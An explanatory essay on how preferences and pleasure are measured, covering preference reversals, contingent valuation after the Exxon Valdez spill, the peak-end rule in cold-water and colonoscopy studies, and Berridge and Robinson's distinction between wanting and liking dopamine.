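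The same thing happened with delayed payments. People usually chose a smaller sum in a year or two over a larger one several years later, but put a higher price on the larger sum. These options involve no gambling, so the effect can't depend entirely on how people understand odds.

But "too high" here means only higher than the student's choices between the bet and cash would justify. This diagnosis takes choices as the standard, but a critic could use prices instead. A reversal shows that two procedures disagree, but not which of them, if either, reflects what the student values. She might think on reflection that winning $4 would make no difference to her week, while $16 would pay for a dinner with her sister. Her price would then be closer to her judgement than her choice was. If she thinks she shouldn't gamble at all, neither answer reveals that. Choices aren't a safe standard in general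 either, since people sometimes choose to repeat the more painful of two trials.

### What 2,000 birds are worth, and 200,000

The prices people state matter more when there are no choices to compare them with. The survival of wild ducks has no market price, so economists who need a figure for it ask people what they would pay, a method called contingent valuation. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Exxon expected the government to use such a survey to claim damages, so it hired researchers to examine the method.

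Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked shoppers in two malls about birds that die in ponds of waste oil. Wire-net covers would prevent the deaths, and oil companies would pass on the cost in higher prices. Each shopper read one of three versions of the questionnaire, which differed only in the number of birds, and stated the most their household would agree to pay each year.

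| Birds saved each year | Mean answer | Median answer | Usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 288 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 286 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 281 |

On average, households would pay 4 cents a bird to save 2,000 birds but less than a twentieth of a cent a bird to save 200,000. Economic theory requires people to pay more for more of something they value, yet most of the statistical tests found no significant difference between the versions. The theory doesn't require the total to rise in proportion to the number of birds, which at 4 cents each would come to $8,000 per household for 200,000 birds.

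In the 2,000-bird version, people who had hunted waterfowl said they would pay considerably more than others, as did people who agreed that any death of these birds is a serious problem. The shoppers' answers apparently reflected how much they cared about waterfowl, which did not depend on which questionnaire they received.

Practitioners of contingent valuation objected that shoppers may not have given the study's question much thought. The questionnaire also described the deaths as "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent" of the region's 8.5 million birds, shares that all sound small. Shoppers may also have valued the covers themselves, which were the same in all three versions.

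The economist Richard Carson gave a broader defence in *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, arguing that respondents in opinion polls react to differences in how a policy is described, and that evidence from contingent valuation itself makes it unlikely that such surveys are typically insensitive to scale. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since Carson had led the State of Alaska's survey on the *Exxon Valdez* spill and Exxon had paid for much of the critical research. A panel appointed by the US government's marine agency and chaired by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow concluded in 1993 that careful surveys could give courts a starting point for assessing damages. According to the OECD, the panel's conclusions did much to spread the method, which became the dominant way of obtaining stated preferences.

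Carson may be right that people usually offer more money for more of a good, but this doesn't settle how far to trust the amounts. In one of their models, Desvousges and colleagues estimated offers of $59 for 2,000 birds and $71 for 200,000. They calculated that this difference would have been statistically significant with about 1,000 people in each group. The survey would then have passed a test of sensitivity to scale, even though people offered only $12 more for a hundred times as many birds. A court putting a figure on the damage would still not know which amount to use.

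### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

An arbitrary number can change how much people say they would pay for ordinary goods. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 business students about goods such as wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would pay that much for each item, and then stated the most they would pay. The students knew the digits were arbitrary, but those whose digits were in the top fifth would pay an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

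The prices were coherent in another respect, since nearly all the students would pay more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for a rare wine than for an ordinary one. Someone looking at only one student's prices would have seen a sensible ranking and no sign that the student's social security number had affected them. Tests of consistency such as the weak axiom can't detect an influence that moves all of a person's prices up or down together.

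Later researchers have found smaller effects. Oscar Bergman and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2010 and found a weaker effect. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported in 2012 that arbitrary numbers had little or no influence on prices for everyday goods and lotteries. In 2014, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated another of the original experiments, in which people stated how much they would need to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise, and found a much weaker effect. Arbitrary numbers probably influence some prices, but it would be a mistake to treat the gap between $56 and $16 as typical.

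### Constructed or discovered

Slovic concluded from results like these that people often have no stored ranking to report. They construct a preference while answering, and different questions lead to different preferences. Baruch Fischhoff took a more moderate view in *Value Elicitation* (1991), arguing that people may have stable answers to familiar questions but must work out their answers to unfamiliar ones from basic values. For example, a shopper may be sure that cruelty to animals is bad without ever having considered what that implies about wire nets.

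Plott, who had failed to get rid of preference reversals in 1979, later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis. In his view, people have consistent preferences but need practice to discover them. He thought people respond impulsively at first in an unfamiliar situation, then become more consistent as they see the results of their decisions and have a reason to care about them.

Both views predict that beginners will be inconsistent, so the reversals in the early experiments don't favour either. If people are discovering preferences, practice should eventually lead them to the same answer, whatever the procedure or starting point. If they are constructing preferences, practice may still make their answers more consistent, but the answers they settle on should depend on the procedure or the starting point.

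The casino and Grether and Plott's second group show that incentives alone don't help the discovery view much. Feedback from repeated markets helps it more. Grether returned to the problem with James Cox in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1993), using repeated auctions, which Collins and James credit with reducing reversals. In another set of auctions, the first round of prices produced the usual reversals, but by the last round the sums involved had shrunk considerably. Some experiments with repetition and feedback have also found that the remaining reversals go equally often in both directions, as one would expect if people were now just making mistakes.

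This is good evidence that practice changes people's prices, but not that it leads them to preferences they already had. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found in 2003 that bids in repeated auctions tended to move towards the prices bidders had just seen, even when those prices told them nothing about the value of what was on sale. A bidder who copies the market will become more consistent without learning anything about her own preferences. The experiment with unpleasant noises seemed stronger evidence that preferences are constructed, because people who started from a low number went on asking for less after many trials, but the effect was much weaker when the experiment was repeated, so I would give it little weight.

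Experience with a good seems to make stated prices more reliable. In a foreword to the bird study, Kevin Boyle recalls two early comparisons of survey answers with real cash transactions. For strawberries, the two did not differ significantly. For permits to hunt deer, the survey answers were wrong by 25 per cent in one experiment and 33 per cent in another, and correct in a third. People who buy strawberries or go hunting have often decided what such things are worth to them. This fits both the discovery view and Fischhoff's view that familiar questions have stable answers.

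The hypothesis offers little help with birds in waste-oil ponds, because people can't pay for their rescue repeatedly and see the result each time. To get a shopper's considered answer, an interviewer would have to help her work out what follows from her basic values, as some now try to do with guided questions. Even then, she could reasonably reply that she wants the ponds covered but doesn't know what each bird is worth.

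## Pleasure and pain recorded during an experience

People can say whether a film they are watching is unpleasant even if they can't say what a bird is worth. Researchers who study pleasure and pain therefore have evidence that the pricing experiments lacked. They ask people how they feel during an experience, then compare those reports with what the same people later say about it and whether they choose to repeat it.

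Kahneman and colleagues call the pleasure or displeasure of a single moment instant utility. Participants report it during the experience, for example by turning a knob or giving a number every minute. Later ratings measure remembered utility, and choices about what to repeat measure decision utility. The experiments tested whether these measures differ in people with normal memories, as they do for the man with two toasters.

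A scale of pleasure and pain needs a zero, and Kahneman and colleagues think the neutral feeling provides one. They compare it to temperature. If you put one hand in a pail of warm water and the other in a slightly warmer pail, both hands will eventually feel neither hot nor cold, so different temperatures can produce the same neutral feeling. If people can recognise "neither pleasant nor unpleasant" as reliably as "neither hot nor cold", researchers can match a person's ratings on different occasions and perhaps compare one person's ratings with another's.

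### Film clips and a medical examination

Barbara Fredrickson and Kahneman showed people 16 short films without a plot. Half were pleasant, such as views of a coral reef, and half were unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each film had a short version of about 45 seconds and a long version of about two minutes. Each viewer saw the short version of half the films and the long version of the rest. Viewers moved a knob throughout to show how they felt, and afterwards rated each film as a whole.

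The average of viewers' ratings at a film's most intense moment and at its end predicted their overall ratings well, with a correlation of 0.77 for pleasant films and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. Psychologists call this pattern the peak-end rule. Once the researchers had allowed for this average, a film's length had almost no correlation with its overall rating (0.06 for pleasant films and −0.02 for unpleasant ones), a result known as duration neglect.

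Viewers might have taken the question about the whole film to mean its worst moment. In a second study, the researchers therefore asked viewers for advice on compiling an unpleasant videotape for future participants while keeping the total unpleasantness as low as possible. By that standard, a long film of an amputation should rank worse than a short one, but length had no effect on the rankings of the films.

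Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same pattern in patients at a Toronto hospital who were having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. Patients reported their discomfort every 60 seconds. The examinations lasted 23 minutes on average and ranged from about four minutes to more than an hour. Patients' later ratings of the total amount of pain had a correlation of 0.67 with the peak-end average and only 0.03 with the length of the examination. The doctors seem to have judged in much the same way, since whether they thought a patient should have had more anaesthetic was almost unrelated to how long the examination had taken.

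For 53 of the patients, an observer estimated the discomfort every minute instead. The peak-end average of these estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later ratings, which Kahneman and colleagues take as a sign that people share a common scale of pain. The correlation shows that pain is partly visible to others, but two patients who wince equally might still feel different amounts.

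### Ninety seconds in cold water

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) tested whether these memories also affect choices in 32 male students at the University of California. In the short trial, a student held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with his other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the experimenter secretly raised the temperature to about 15°C, which is still unpleasant. The order of the trials varied between students. During each trial, the student used a dial to report his discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. He expected a third trial, and the experimenter let him choose which of the first two to repeat.

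Twenty-two of the 32 students (69 per cent) chose the long trial. None would have done so if they had been trying only to minimise their pain, since the long trial included everything in the short one plus another half-minute of discomfort. Average discomfort after 60 seconds was nearly the same in both trials (8.4 and 8.3), and in the long trial it then fell by 2.65 points. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11. In a second experiment, without the dial, 24 of 37 participants chose the long trial. The samples were small, but across both experiments two-thirds of participants preferred it.

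Only 17 of the 32 students knew that the long trial had lasted longer. Nine saw no difference, and six thought it had been shorter. But students' choices correlated only weakly with their judgements of length (0.16), and strongly with their judgements of overall discomfort (0.80). On average, they said that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, which the readings from their own dials contradict. One student, after comparing the lengths of the trials, muttered that his choice "doesn't seem to make much sense".

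Charles Schreiber and Kahneman got a similar result with noise. People heard an unpleasant sound for ten seconds at 78 decibels, and the same sound followed by four more seconds at 66 decibels. More of them chose to hear the longer version again, and they didn't learn to avoid the longer sounds over ten decisions.

### Adding up the moments

To say that one experience contains more pain than another, we need a rule for adding up moments. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a machine that would continuously record a person's pleasure as a curve, and he measured happiness by the area under it. *Back to Bentham?* derives this rule from assumptions about profiles, which are records of instant utility over a period, with pleasure above zero and pain below it.

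1. Adding a neutral stretch to a profile doesn't change its total utility.
2. Raising instant utility at any moment never lowers the total.
3. Replacing part of a profile with a part that has a higher total raises the total for the whole.

With some technical conditions, these axioms hold if and only if there is a function v that ranks profiles by

∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is instant utility at time t. The function v never decreases, and it gives a neutral moment the value 0. It converts ratings into amounts, since a pain of 8 might be more than twice as bad as a pain of 4.

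We can see roughly why this works by cutting a profile into short slices of equal length. The first axiom implies that a minute of pain followed by a neutral minute is exactly as bad as a neutral minute followed by the same pain, so a slice counts the same wherever it comes. The third implies that the slices around it don't affect what it adds. The total is therefore a sum with one term for each slice, and the sum becomes an integral as the slices get thinner. A fourth axiom makes v unnecessary. It requires that the better of two profiles stays better if we raise both by the same amount for the same length of time. The total is then the integral of u(t) itself.

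In an early study, Carol Varey and Kahneman showed people series of discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly made every five minutes during an experience such as listening to loud drilling. One series was 2, 5, 8 and another was 2, 5, 8, 4. In the table, each rating is assumed to hold for five minutes and to measure how bad each moment is.

| Measure of discomfort | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 5, 8, 4 | Worse episode |
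|---|---|---|---|
| Integral (rating × minutes) | 75 | 95 | Longer |
| Average of peak and end | 8 | 6 | Shorter |
| Average of all ratings | 5 | 4.75 | Shorter |

Participants judged the shorter episode to be much worse, as both averages predict.

The claim that the cold-water students chose more pain doesn't depend on how their dials were calibrated, because it uses only the fact that the water still hurt during the last 30 seconds of the long trial. Under the first axiom, adding 30 neutral seconds to the short trial doesn't change its total. Under the second, replacing those neutral seconds with the last 30 seconds of the long trial can't improve the total. Under the third, the replacement makes the total worse if the painful seconds count as worse than neutral.

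The third axiom requires each moment's rating to contain everything relevant about that moment, including any effect of what came before or what the person expects to come next. Whether you would enjoy a strenuous walk this afternoon more than a book depends on whether you spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer. If a profile listed activities, we couldn't say what the walk adds without knowing about the tennis. Kahneman and colleagues avoid this problem by listing feelings instead, because tired legs will already have lowered the rating of the walk. But anything important that is missing from the ratings will also be missing from their total.

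The total also doesn't depend on the order or date of the moments, so a later pain counts as much as an earlier one. This matters for habits that bring brief pleasures and long discomforts. Suppose each cigarette gives a smoker ten minutes of pleasure and then 110 minutes of mild craving. Her total is positive only if the pleasure is, on average, more than 11 times as strong as the craving. If she remembers mainly the strongest moments, she may think well of smoking even when the total is negative. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that duration neglect helps explain why some addicts don't regret their addiction.

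### How well the peak-end rule has held up

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak-end measure and people's overall evaluations. Duration had essentially no effect. But the average of all moments predicted the evaluations about as well as the peak and end did.

Someone who reports an average also leaves out duration, so the evidence for duration neglect is stronger than the evidence that peaks and ends have a special influence. If memory follows the peak and the end, a doctor should take particular care over the last few minutes of a painful procedure, but if it follows the average, relief in the middle should help just as much. Stephanie Tully and Tom Meyvis argued in 2016 that people don't inherently give endings extra weight.

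*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports a randomised trial of a gentler ending with 682 patients. Half were assigned to have the tip of the instrument left in the rectum for up to three minutes before the doctor removed it. To keep the rest of the examination the same, staff opened the envelope with each patient's assignment only at the final stage.

| | Standard | Extended |
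|---|---|---|
| Average length (minutes) | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Pain in last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Remembered discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The extended group remembered the examination as less unpleasant, but they may not have had more pain in total. Average pain and length were practically uncorrelated, so multiplying them gives a fair estimate of total pain, about 99 for the standard group and 97 for the extended group. For any one patient, keeping the instrument in longer presumably added a little discomfort. But unlike the cold-water experiment, the trial doesn't show that people thought better of an experience that contained more pain.

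The trial also doesn't settle whether peaks and ends matter more than the rest of the experience. Remembered discomfort correlated more strongly with average pain (0.56) than with peak pain (0.44), pain at the end (0.33) or duration (0.10). The evidence on behaviour is weaker still. The difference in return rates became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for patients' history, the reason for the examination and what the doctor found. After adjustment, the odds of returning were 41 per cent higher in the extended group, but the data were compatible with an increase of anywhere from 2 to 96 per cent.

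How much duration affects people's judgments also depends on what they are asked. Loewenstein and Ariely (2000), in *When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?*, played people annoying sounds that lasted 10, 15 or 22.5 seconds. Some participants rated each sound separately, as in most of the earlier studies. Others compared each sound with a standard one, named the payment they would want for hearing it again, or chose between it and the standard. Duration affected the separate ratings less than it affected the other responses.

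Loewenstein and Ariely suggest that people often have a good reason to leave duration out of a rating. If a colleague asks how your trip to the Grand Canyon was, he probably wants to know whether to go. If you had one spectacular day there, you would mislead him by calling the trip "awful" because it was short. He can decide how long to stay, so a rating that describes a typical day is more useful to him. The same applies to ratings you remember for your own later use, as long as you will know or control the duration next time. This explanation fits the film ratings better than the cold-water choices, because the students choosing between cold-water trials knew that the experimenter would repeat the chosen trial exactly.

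### Whether the students made a mistake

Kahneman and colleagues call the choice of the long cold-water trial a mistake. None of the students mentioned an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile, and relief was greater after the short trial. The researchers also doubt that a student would turn down a dry towel after 60 seconds to stay in the slowly warming water. In unpublished experiments, people who compared descriptions of a short and a long trial almost always chose the short one.

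This is good evidence that the students chose badly by their own standard. They seem to have been trying to pick the less unpleasant trial, but most picked the one that was more unpleasant by their own readings. It doesn't follow that everyone who chooses more pain for a better ending makes the same mistake.

Loewenstein and Ariely point out that a person can take full account of duration and still prefer the longer episode. Suppose she adds up her pain ratings, but also dislikes it when the pain gets worse, so she adds the final change to the sum. A lower total is better. The series 2, 5, 8 scores 15 + 3 = 18, and the series 2, 5, 8, 4 scores 19 − 4 = 15, so she prefers the longer one. Someone who chooses the long trial may therefore still care about duration, as long as she also cares enough about the ending.

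People often defend such preferences. Most would rather have four dental treatments with pain levels of 5, 4, 3 and 2 than the same treatments in the opposite order. Many workers want their wages to rise over time, even after hearing the case for taking the money earlier. Loewenstein and Ariely conclude that we should be wary of calling these preferences errors, since people normally want to change a choice once they see that it breaks a rule they accept. The dental preference is easier to defend than the cold-water choice, though, because the total pain is the same in either order.

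Memory and anticipation can also justify accepting more pain. A patient may sensibly prefer a longer colonoscopy with a gentle ending if it makes her dread the next one less. In the 2003 trial, the extra time averaged less than a minute at a low level of pain, so one evening with less dread could easily make up for it. If she values the examination for her health, an uncomfortable minute that made her more likely to come back would also be worthwhile.

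Doctors have to decide whether to follow the judgement patients make before a procedure or the one they make after experiencing it. Kahneman and colleagues expect that few patients would agree in advance to extra pain whose only benefit is a better memory. Yet their results suggest that patients who had experienced the procedure both with and without the extra pain would usually choose the longer version with it, and we normally trust a choice more if it comes from experience. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, treats this as a moral problem for doctors, but Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argues that the experiments pose no serious ethical dilemma.

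### Whether an episode can be judged by itself

*Back to Bentham?* applies its theory only to cases where a separate value judgement has made experience a relevant criterion, and says the set of such cases is "certainly not empty". In *Back to Kahneman*, Read (2024) asks what this judgement would require and doubts that we can often make it with confidence.

One requirement is that the measure cover everything the person feels. Patients in the colonoscopy studies rated their pain, but they may also have felt fear, hope or curiosity. Someone who rates her happiness at a party may rate only the party and leave out her worry about a medical test. In either case, the total would omit part of how the person felt.

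The other requirement is that the episode be independent of the rest of the person's life, so that it would add the same amount of utility to any life. Read couldn't think of an episode that meets this condition. He had a painful colonoscopy as a doctoral student, and he writes that the memory still makes him double up in fear. A record that stopped when the doctor removed the instrument would leave out decades of that fear. A longer record would still leave out some effects unless it covered a whole life.

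He makes the same point about a story that Kahneman liked to tell. A man was enjoying a recording of a symphony until a terrible screech at the end, which he said had ruined the whole experience. Kahneman replied that it had ruined only his memory, since the man had already had most of the pleasure. But remembering is also an experience, and the man may relive his disappointment for years.

Comparing two nearly identical episodes is easier, because any effects they share cancel out. The experiment showed that the two cold-water trials, though similar, left different memories, so their effects do not fully cancel. The long trial would be better overall only if the worse memory of the short trial caused more displeasure than 30 extra seconds in cold water. That seems unlikely for students who would soon forget both, but it is quite possible for patients who have to return for colonoscopies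 every few years. Such comparisons therefore probably work in some cases, though these may be limited to brief and unimportant experiences.

Even a perfect record of the pleasure and pain in a whole life might leave out something that matters. Read imagines that Vincent van Gogh, at least the van Gogh of legend, had less pleasure and more pain than people who lived unremarkable lives. He might still have chosen his own life over a happier one without painting. The record could show how much happiness he would give up by choosing it, but not whether the painting was worth that sacrifice.

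### Using experience to judge policies

In 2005 Kahneman and the economist Robert Sugden explored basing economic appraisal on experienced utility instead of preferences. Their case starts from errors people make in predicting how they will feel. People underestimate how much they will get used to a change, and they exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about at the time. For example, a resident asked what a new park is worth is thinking about the park, but she may hardly notice it on an ordinary day.

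Kahneman and colleagues report similar errors. In two experiments, people could not predict how their enjoyment of ice cream, low-fat yogurt or music would change over a week of repeated eating or listening. People also overestimate how miserable paraplegics are, perhaps because they imagine the accident and not the years that follow.

As an alternative to stated-preference surveys, Kahneman and Sugden considered the day reconstruction method, in which people divide the previous day into episodes and report how they felt during each one. A city could use it to compare the days of people who live near a park with those of people who don't, without asking anyone to put a price on the park. It would have to make sure that the two groups didn't differ in other ways, such as income. The method also relies on memory, but only of the previous day. The wording of the questions probably matters too.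 Back (2025) reports that the influence of peaks and ends on later judgements of well-being depended on how general the question was and on whether a peak meant a moment, a day or a week.

Better measures of experience would not by themselves entitle a government to overrule people's choices. *Back to Bentham?* explicitly declines to support paternalism. The experiments weaken one common argument against it, that people generally know what is good for them. But Kahneman and colleagues think other arguments are sounder, such as the value of freedom and the risk that officials will abuse their power.

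Experienced utility is also a poor guide to the value of things people care about for reasons other than their own feelings. Covering the waste-oil ponds would hardly change how shoppers who never see the birds feel during the day, so comparing their feelings before and after would show almost no benefit. But a shopper can think the birds' deaths are a serious problem without misjudging how she will feel, because she wants the ponds covered for the birds' sake.

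## Wanting and liking in the brain

People tend to pursue what they enjoy, but the psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have argued since 1989 that two different processes in the brain produce the attraction and the enjoyment, and that either can change without the other.

In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) distinguish "wanting" a reward from "liking" it. Wanting, also called incentive salience, makes a reward, or a sign of it, attract attention and draw the animal or person towards it. Liking is the reaction of pleasure when the reward arrives. Berridge and Robinson put both words in quotation marks because the words refer to underlying processes that usually cause conscious desire and pleasure but can occur without them.

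Their main claim concerns dopamine, a chemical that some nerve cells use to signal to others. In the 1980s the dominant theory was that dopamine produced pleasure. Animals stop working for food if a drug blocks their dopamine receptors, so Roy Wise inferred that food no longer pleased them. But an animal would also stop working if it still enjoyed food as much but no longer felt drawn to it. Wise later withdrew his hypothesis.

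### Reading a rat's face

Researchers usually measure how rewarding an animal finds something by how much of it the animal consumes, how often it chooses it or how hard it works for it. These all measure wanting. To infer liking from them, researchers must assume that animals want things exactly as much as they like them. Economists made a similar assumption, that choices contain all the information about pleasure.

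Facial reactions offer a separate measure of liking. Babies react differently to sweet and bitter tastes on the day they are born. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they taste sugar, and gape and shake their heads when they taste bitter quinine. Berridge and Robinson pumped solutions into rats' mouths through a tube, filmed their faces and counted the reactions in slow-motion playback. The rats did not have to do anything to get the taste, so the count did not depend on how much they wanted it.

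In the main 1998 experiment, the researchers injected a nerve poison into the brains of 28 rats to destroy their dopamine. They analysed the 12 that refused all food throughout the tests and were fed liquid through a stomach tube. Eight of these had lost more than 98 per cent of the dopamine in the neostriatum, a region involved in movement and reward. Three had lost more than 99 per cent both there and in the nucleus accumbens, another reward region. The 12 rats showed about as many liking reactions to sugar as healthy rats did, and both groups reacted more to a stronger solution.

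Jane Stewart had objected to an earlier version of the experiment because the brainstem can produce these reactions by itself, so the faces might have been reflexes that no longer showed how the rest of the brain evaluated the food. Berridge and Robinson therefore gave the rats a new taste that they liked, followed by a chemical that made them ill. Rats without dopamine learned to gape at the taste, which rats can't learn to do if their brainstem is disconnected from the forebrain. Diazepam, which makes food more palatable to healthy rats, also increased liking reactions in the rats without dopamine. These results answer Stewart's objection fairly well. With so few rats, the researchers could have missed a modest loss of pleasure, but they are unlikely to have missed the complete loss that Wise's hypothesis predicted.

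Peciña, Cagniard and colleagues (2003), in *Hyperdopaminergic Mutant Mice Have Higher "Wanting" But Not "Liking" for Sweet Rewards*, tested the opposite change. Their mutant mice had 10 per cent of the normal amount of a protein that clears dopamine, which left 70 per cent more dopamine between their nerve cells. On a runway with a sweet reward at the end, the mutants set off sooner than normal mice, paused less and were harder to distract. But they showed no more liking reactions than normal mice when they tasted sugar. The table lists two other results that Berridge and Robinson describe.

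| Change to the brain | Wanting | Liking reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine destroyed (rats) | Stopped eating | About the same |
| Dopamine raised (mice) | Pursued sugar more keenly | About the same |
| Lateral hypothalamus stimulated electrically (rats) | Ate avidly | No increase, and if anything more disgust |
| Morphine (rats) | Ate more | Increased |

The morphine result matters because it shows that the facial measure can detect an increase in liking when there is one.

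Researchers have disputed the measure. Linda Parker and colleagues reported that a dopamine-blocking drug gradually made rats like a taste less if the taste lasted several minutes, but when the two sides re-examined this together, they failed to reproduce the crucial result. A more basic limitation is that we can't tell from a rat's face what the rat feels. Under Berridge and Robinson's definition, liking can occur without conscious pleasure, so it is not the same as the experienced utility that people report by turning a dial. The method also works only for tastes, so researchers can't use it to find out whether a rat enjoys cocaine.

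### Drawn to a taste that had always been disgusting

If wanting depended on memories of pleasure, an animal should never approach a sign of something it has always hated. Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this with 12 rats. Whenever one metal lever slid into the cage with a sound, a tube squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar, and a third by nothing. The rats soon learned to nibble the sugar lever and turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

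After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that made their bodies react as if they were short of salt, a state they had never been in. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any solution. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed and gnawed it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, while their interest in the other two levers didn't increase. Their attraction to the salt lever partly reversed some days later, once their salt levels had returned to normal.

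The experiment shows that wanting need not follow remembered pleasure. It doesn't show that wanting can occur without any pleasure, because more than 80 per cent of the rats also made liking faces at the lever, and they liked the salt when they tasted it again later that day.

In some earlier experiments, by contrast, salt-deprived rats did not perform an action that had earned them salt until they had tasted salt while deprived and found it good. A distinctive cue may therefore attract an animal before it has learned that the reward is now worth having.

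Another experiment separates wanting from pleasure more completely. Rats normally touch a rod that gives them a mild shock only once or twice, then avoid it. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) describe how researchers used light to stimulate rats' amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion and motivation, whenever the rats were near the rod. These rats hovered over the rod, touched it repeatedly and climbed a barrier to get back to it, though nothing suggested that they had come to enjoy the shocks. When researchers paired the same stimulation with sugar or cocaine instead, rats pursued whichever one it had accompanied and ignored the other.

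### Whether dopamine is a learning signal

Many neuroscientists think dopamine mainly helps animals learn. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys and found that at first they fired when a pleasant liquid arrived. After a light had repeatedly come before the liquid, the neurons fired at the light and often no longer at the liquid. On the learning account, dopamine signals a prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected. A monkey that expects 0 and gets 1 has an error of 1. Once the light leads it to expect 1, the liquid produces an error of 0, and the positive error occurs when the light unexpectedly appears.

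The recordings are hard to explain with the pleasure theory, since the liquid presumably still tasted good. They fit the learning account, but they also fit Berridge and Robinson's, because the light could have become something the monkey wanted. To choose between these two accounts, researchers have to change dopamine and see what happens.

Two experiments of this kind favour the wanting account of dopamine. According to *Dopamine in the Brain*, mice that could not make dopamine still learned where to find food in a maze if they first had caffeine to get them moving. Researchers discovered this by later restoring the mice's dopamine and testing them again. *Dopamine scales performance in the absence of new learning* (2006) describes mice that worked harder at tasks they already knew after researchers raised their dopamine. Neither result rules out a role for dopamine in ordinary learning.

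The salt lever is a problem for a simple learning account, on which the lever should have stayed repulsive until the rats had tasted salt again and liked it. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* handles such cases by letting the body's current state change the learned value. Leaving out later rewards, the version that Mike Robinson and Berridge use for the salt lever is

attraction = r + log κ,

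where r is the learned value and κ represents the current state. In the state in which the rat learned, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so a lever with a learned value of −2 stays at −2. If salt deprivation raises κ to 20, log κ is about 3 (using natural logarithms), and the lever is suddenly worth about +1.

Learning theorists can make a similar change. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* adds a term for how far the body is from its normal balance, which brings the two kinds of account closer together. It is also unclear how much the salt result depended on dopamine. Mike Robinson and Berridge found increased activity in dopamine-related regions of other rats in the same state, but they did not block dopamine. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did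 not change salt appetite.

A third account links dopamine to effort. *Putting desire on a budget* cites experiments by John Salamone and colleagues in which changes in dopamine did not affect which of two foods animals preferred when both were freely available. When the preferred food took work to get, more dopamine made them work harder for it. The mutant mice on the runway may therefore have minded the running less, rather than wanting the sugar more, but in either case their behavior changed without their liking sugar more.

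### Addiction and the evidence from people

Robinson and Berridge applied their distinction to addiction in 1993. According to their incentive-sensitisation theory, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of some people overreact to drugs and to reminders of them, such as a syringe or a familiar street corner. These people then want the drugs more, but like them no more than before, or even less. The change can last for years, so they can relapse long after withdrawal is over. It doesn't happen to everyone, and only 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted.

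The main alternative theory is that addicts take drugs to escape withdrawal symptoms. Many surely do, but people also relapse after months without symptoms, and stopping cocaine often causes only mild ones. Another theory is that addiction is a habit. This explains why someone might light a cigarette without noticing, but not why some addicts are so ingenious at raising money and finding a dealer.

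Experiments with people can use what participants report instead of their facial expressions. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* summarises studies in which researchers blocked people's dopamine receptors with drugs or reduced their dopamine through diet. Participants' pleasantness ratings for food, cocaine or heroin did not change, but they felt less desire for more. Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine cells, yet patients who have become apathetic still give chocolate milkshakes normal pleasantness ratings.

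Treatment for Parkinson's can have the opposite effect. Up to 45 per cent of patients who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, in some cases to gamble, shop or binge on food. Some patients on another drug, L-dopa, take far more than prescribed and visit several neurologists to get it, though they don't necessarily like it more than other patients do. This is probably the best human evidence, because the medication changes dopamine directly and the urges are new.

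In a study of problem drinkers, those who developed an alcohol use disorder over ten years reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high. *Investigating mood-modification, withdrawal, and sensitization in compulsive sexual behaviour* found that people with compulsive sexual behaviour wanted sexual material more than other people did but did not like it more. The researchers had also predicted that the gap in wanting would widen as the material became more explicit, but it didn't.

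People can also want something without knowing it. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very small dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The dose was too weak for them to feel. They said both buttons were worthless and that they had tried each equally often, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

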